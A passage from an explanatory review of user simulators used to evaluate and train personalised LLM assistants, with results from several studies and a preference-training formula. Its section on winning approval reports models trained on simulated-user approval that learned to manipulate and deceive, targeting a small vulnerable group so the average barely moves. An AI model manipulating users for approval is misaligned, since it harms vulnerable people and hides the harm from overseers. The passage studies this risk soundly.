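Dou and colleagues were more favourable towards simulated users in *SimulatorArena* (2025). They collected 909 conversations in which people used language models for maths tutoring or document writing, then rated the model. Simulators given a profile of the user agreed more closely with human evaluations than those without one. When Naous and colleagues tested their own simulators on these conversations, the rank correlation with people's ratings was between 0.38 and 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for prompted models of the same sizes.

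A simulator that ranks two assistants in the same order as users do can help a developer choose between them, even if its ratings are too generous to show whether users would be happy with either.

### Whether the training helps real users

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, judged user simulators by the assistants trained with them. They trained copies of one small assistant, changing only the simulator. One simulator was a language model prompted to play a user, and another was the same model after further training on users' messages from WildChat. In a study, 283 participants talked to the resulting assistants and chose between them.

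The assistant trained with the prompted simulator won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, with a margin of error of 4.2 points, so people noticed no clear improvement. The assistant trained with the other simulator won 58.1% of comparisons against the untrained assistant and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the prompted simulator.

In an automated test, language-model judges preferred the assistant trained with the prompted simulator to the untrained one 55.4% of the time (margin of error 2.7 points), but people did not detect an improvement.

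Suh and colleagues suggest that prompted simulators are too predictable, so the assistant practises on a narrow range of conversations. In the automated test, a larger prompted simulator brought no clear gain. With simulators trained on real messages, increasing the size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the assistant's win rate against its untrained version from 67.9% to 75.0%. Training simulators on real messages helped most in creative writing and made no significant difference in maths or programming.

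The tasks may explain why these results differ from those of Zhou and colleagues, whose specially trained simulators scored poorly. A τ-bench customer has to follow a detailed brief, whereas a user in an open conversation needs only a general aim. A small model trained on real messages may therefore simulate τ-bench customers poorly but still work well as a training partner in open conversation.

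Sun and colleagues also tested their approach with people and report that training with simulated users significantly improved real users' satisfaction during coding tasks. The two studies are good evidence that this kind of training can help people. But Suh and colleagues measured which assistant people generally preferred, so their results do not show whether an assistant can adapt to one person's wishes.

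### When an agent learns to win approval

An agent rewarded for approval benefits from anything that increases approval, whether or not it helps the user. In one example from the instructions for RLPA's judge, a user who loves cooking mentions a failed soufflé, and the chatbot explains the common causes. The reply scores 0 because it is too formal and rather dull. That standard may be reasonable for small talk between strangers, but it would teach an assistant to be entertaining instead of useful.

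As a precaution, Zhao and colleagues told the simulated user to object to excessive flattery and the judge to reject shallow praise. These rules cover only the tricks the researchers thought of in advance.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive these users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving well with everyone else.

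A short calculation shows why a small group is enough. Suppose an honest reply earns an average approval of 0.6 from everybody, while a manipulative one earns 0.9 from vulnerable users and 0.1 from others. If 2% of users are vulnerable, the average approval is:

- **Honest with everybody:** 0.600
- **Manipulative with everybody:** 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116
- **Manipulative only with vulnerable users:** 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.606

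Targeting earns the most but raises the average by only 0.006, so a developer who watched the average would probably miss it. Personalisation adds to the danger because an agent that can infer a user's profile can also infer who is vulnerable. Zhao and colleagues list manipulation among the risks of their approach.

Williams and colleagues also tried adding safety training and using language models to filter out harmful replies. These measures helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes producing subtler manipulation. Because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react, the experiment shows that models can learn to exploit weaknesses in those users, but not how common such weaknesses are in people.

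Later work has looked for rewards that are harder to win by deception. Liang and colleagues cite *hindsight simulation* as an inspiration. In this approach, the user gives feedback after seeing the consequences of a reply. For example, a false claim that a table is booked might please a user during the chat, but not after they arrive at the restaurant. Naous and colleagues describe a 2025 method that penalises deception directly, using a separate judge to score each turn.

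The reward that Sun and colleagues use also offers some protection, because most of it depends on whether the agent solved a task with a known answer, and the agent can't change that by charming the simulated user. This works for programming and research questions, but not for a user's taste in conversation, which has no known correct answer.

### Learning from real conversations

People often ask again after a poor answer, and their new request can reveal what was wrong without the need for a simulated user. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found that in 26.5% of user messages in WildChat, the user retried a request and included some feedback. Only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction.

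They turned these messages into training data by having a language model rewrite the unsatisfactory answer in the light of the user's feedback. This gives a pairwise comparison in which the rewrite, y⁺, beats the original, y⁻. A language model also summarises the user's past conversations in a short description, p. For a request x, training then increases

log σ(β{log[π(y⁺ | x, p)/π₀(y⁺ | x, p)] − log[π(y⁻ | x, p)/π₀(y⁻ | x, p)]})

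where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the change in an answer's log-probability in place of its reward. If training doubles the probability of the rewrite and halves that of the original answer, the difference inside the braces is log 4. With β = 1, the formula then gives the rewrite an 80% chance of being preferred.

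Many requests have no useful follow-up. For each of these, Jin and colleagues generated 64 answers and picked the best and the worst with a reward model that took the user's description into account. In an automated test of personalisation, the resulting model beat ChatGPT's original answers 61.0% of the time. A model trained with a reward that ignored the user's description won 52.7% of the time, and the model before training won 38.2%.

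Ten people also compared answers from the trained and untrained models, judging 50 examples each. They preferred the model trained on rewrites 72.6% of the time and the one trained with user-based rewards 74.0% of the time.

Even this method depends heavily on language models. Jin and colleagues wanted to avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, so they kept the users' messages and had another model, Llama, recreate the assistant's side of each conversation. The users' complaints therefore referred to answers that were no longer in the data. For reasoning tasks, they had no suitable collection of real conversations, so they simulated users who pointed out mistakes.

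Real feedback was also noisy. Training on unfiltered rewrites improved the score for overall user preference by only 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points when a reward model first removed low-quality examples. Jin and colleagues count feedback that conflicts with common expectations as noise. Filtering it out, like screening crowd workers, may remove the wishes that a personalised agent needs to learn.

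The ten participants judged a random sample of other people's conversations. They preferred the new answers, but only the original users could have said whether those answers suited them.
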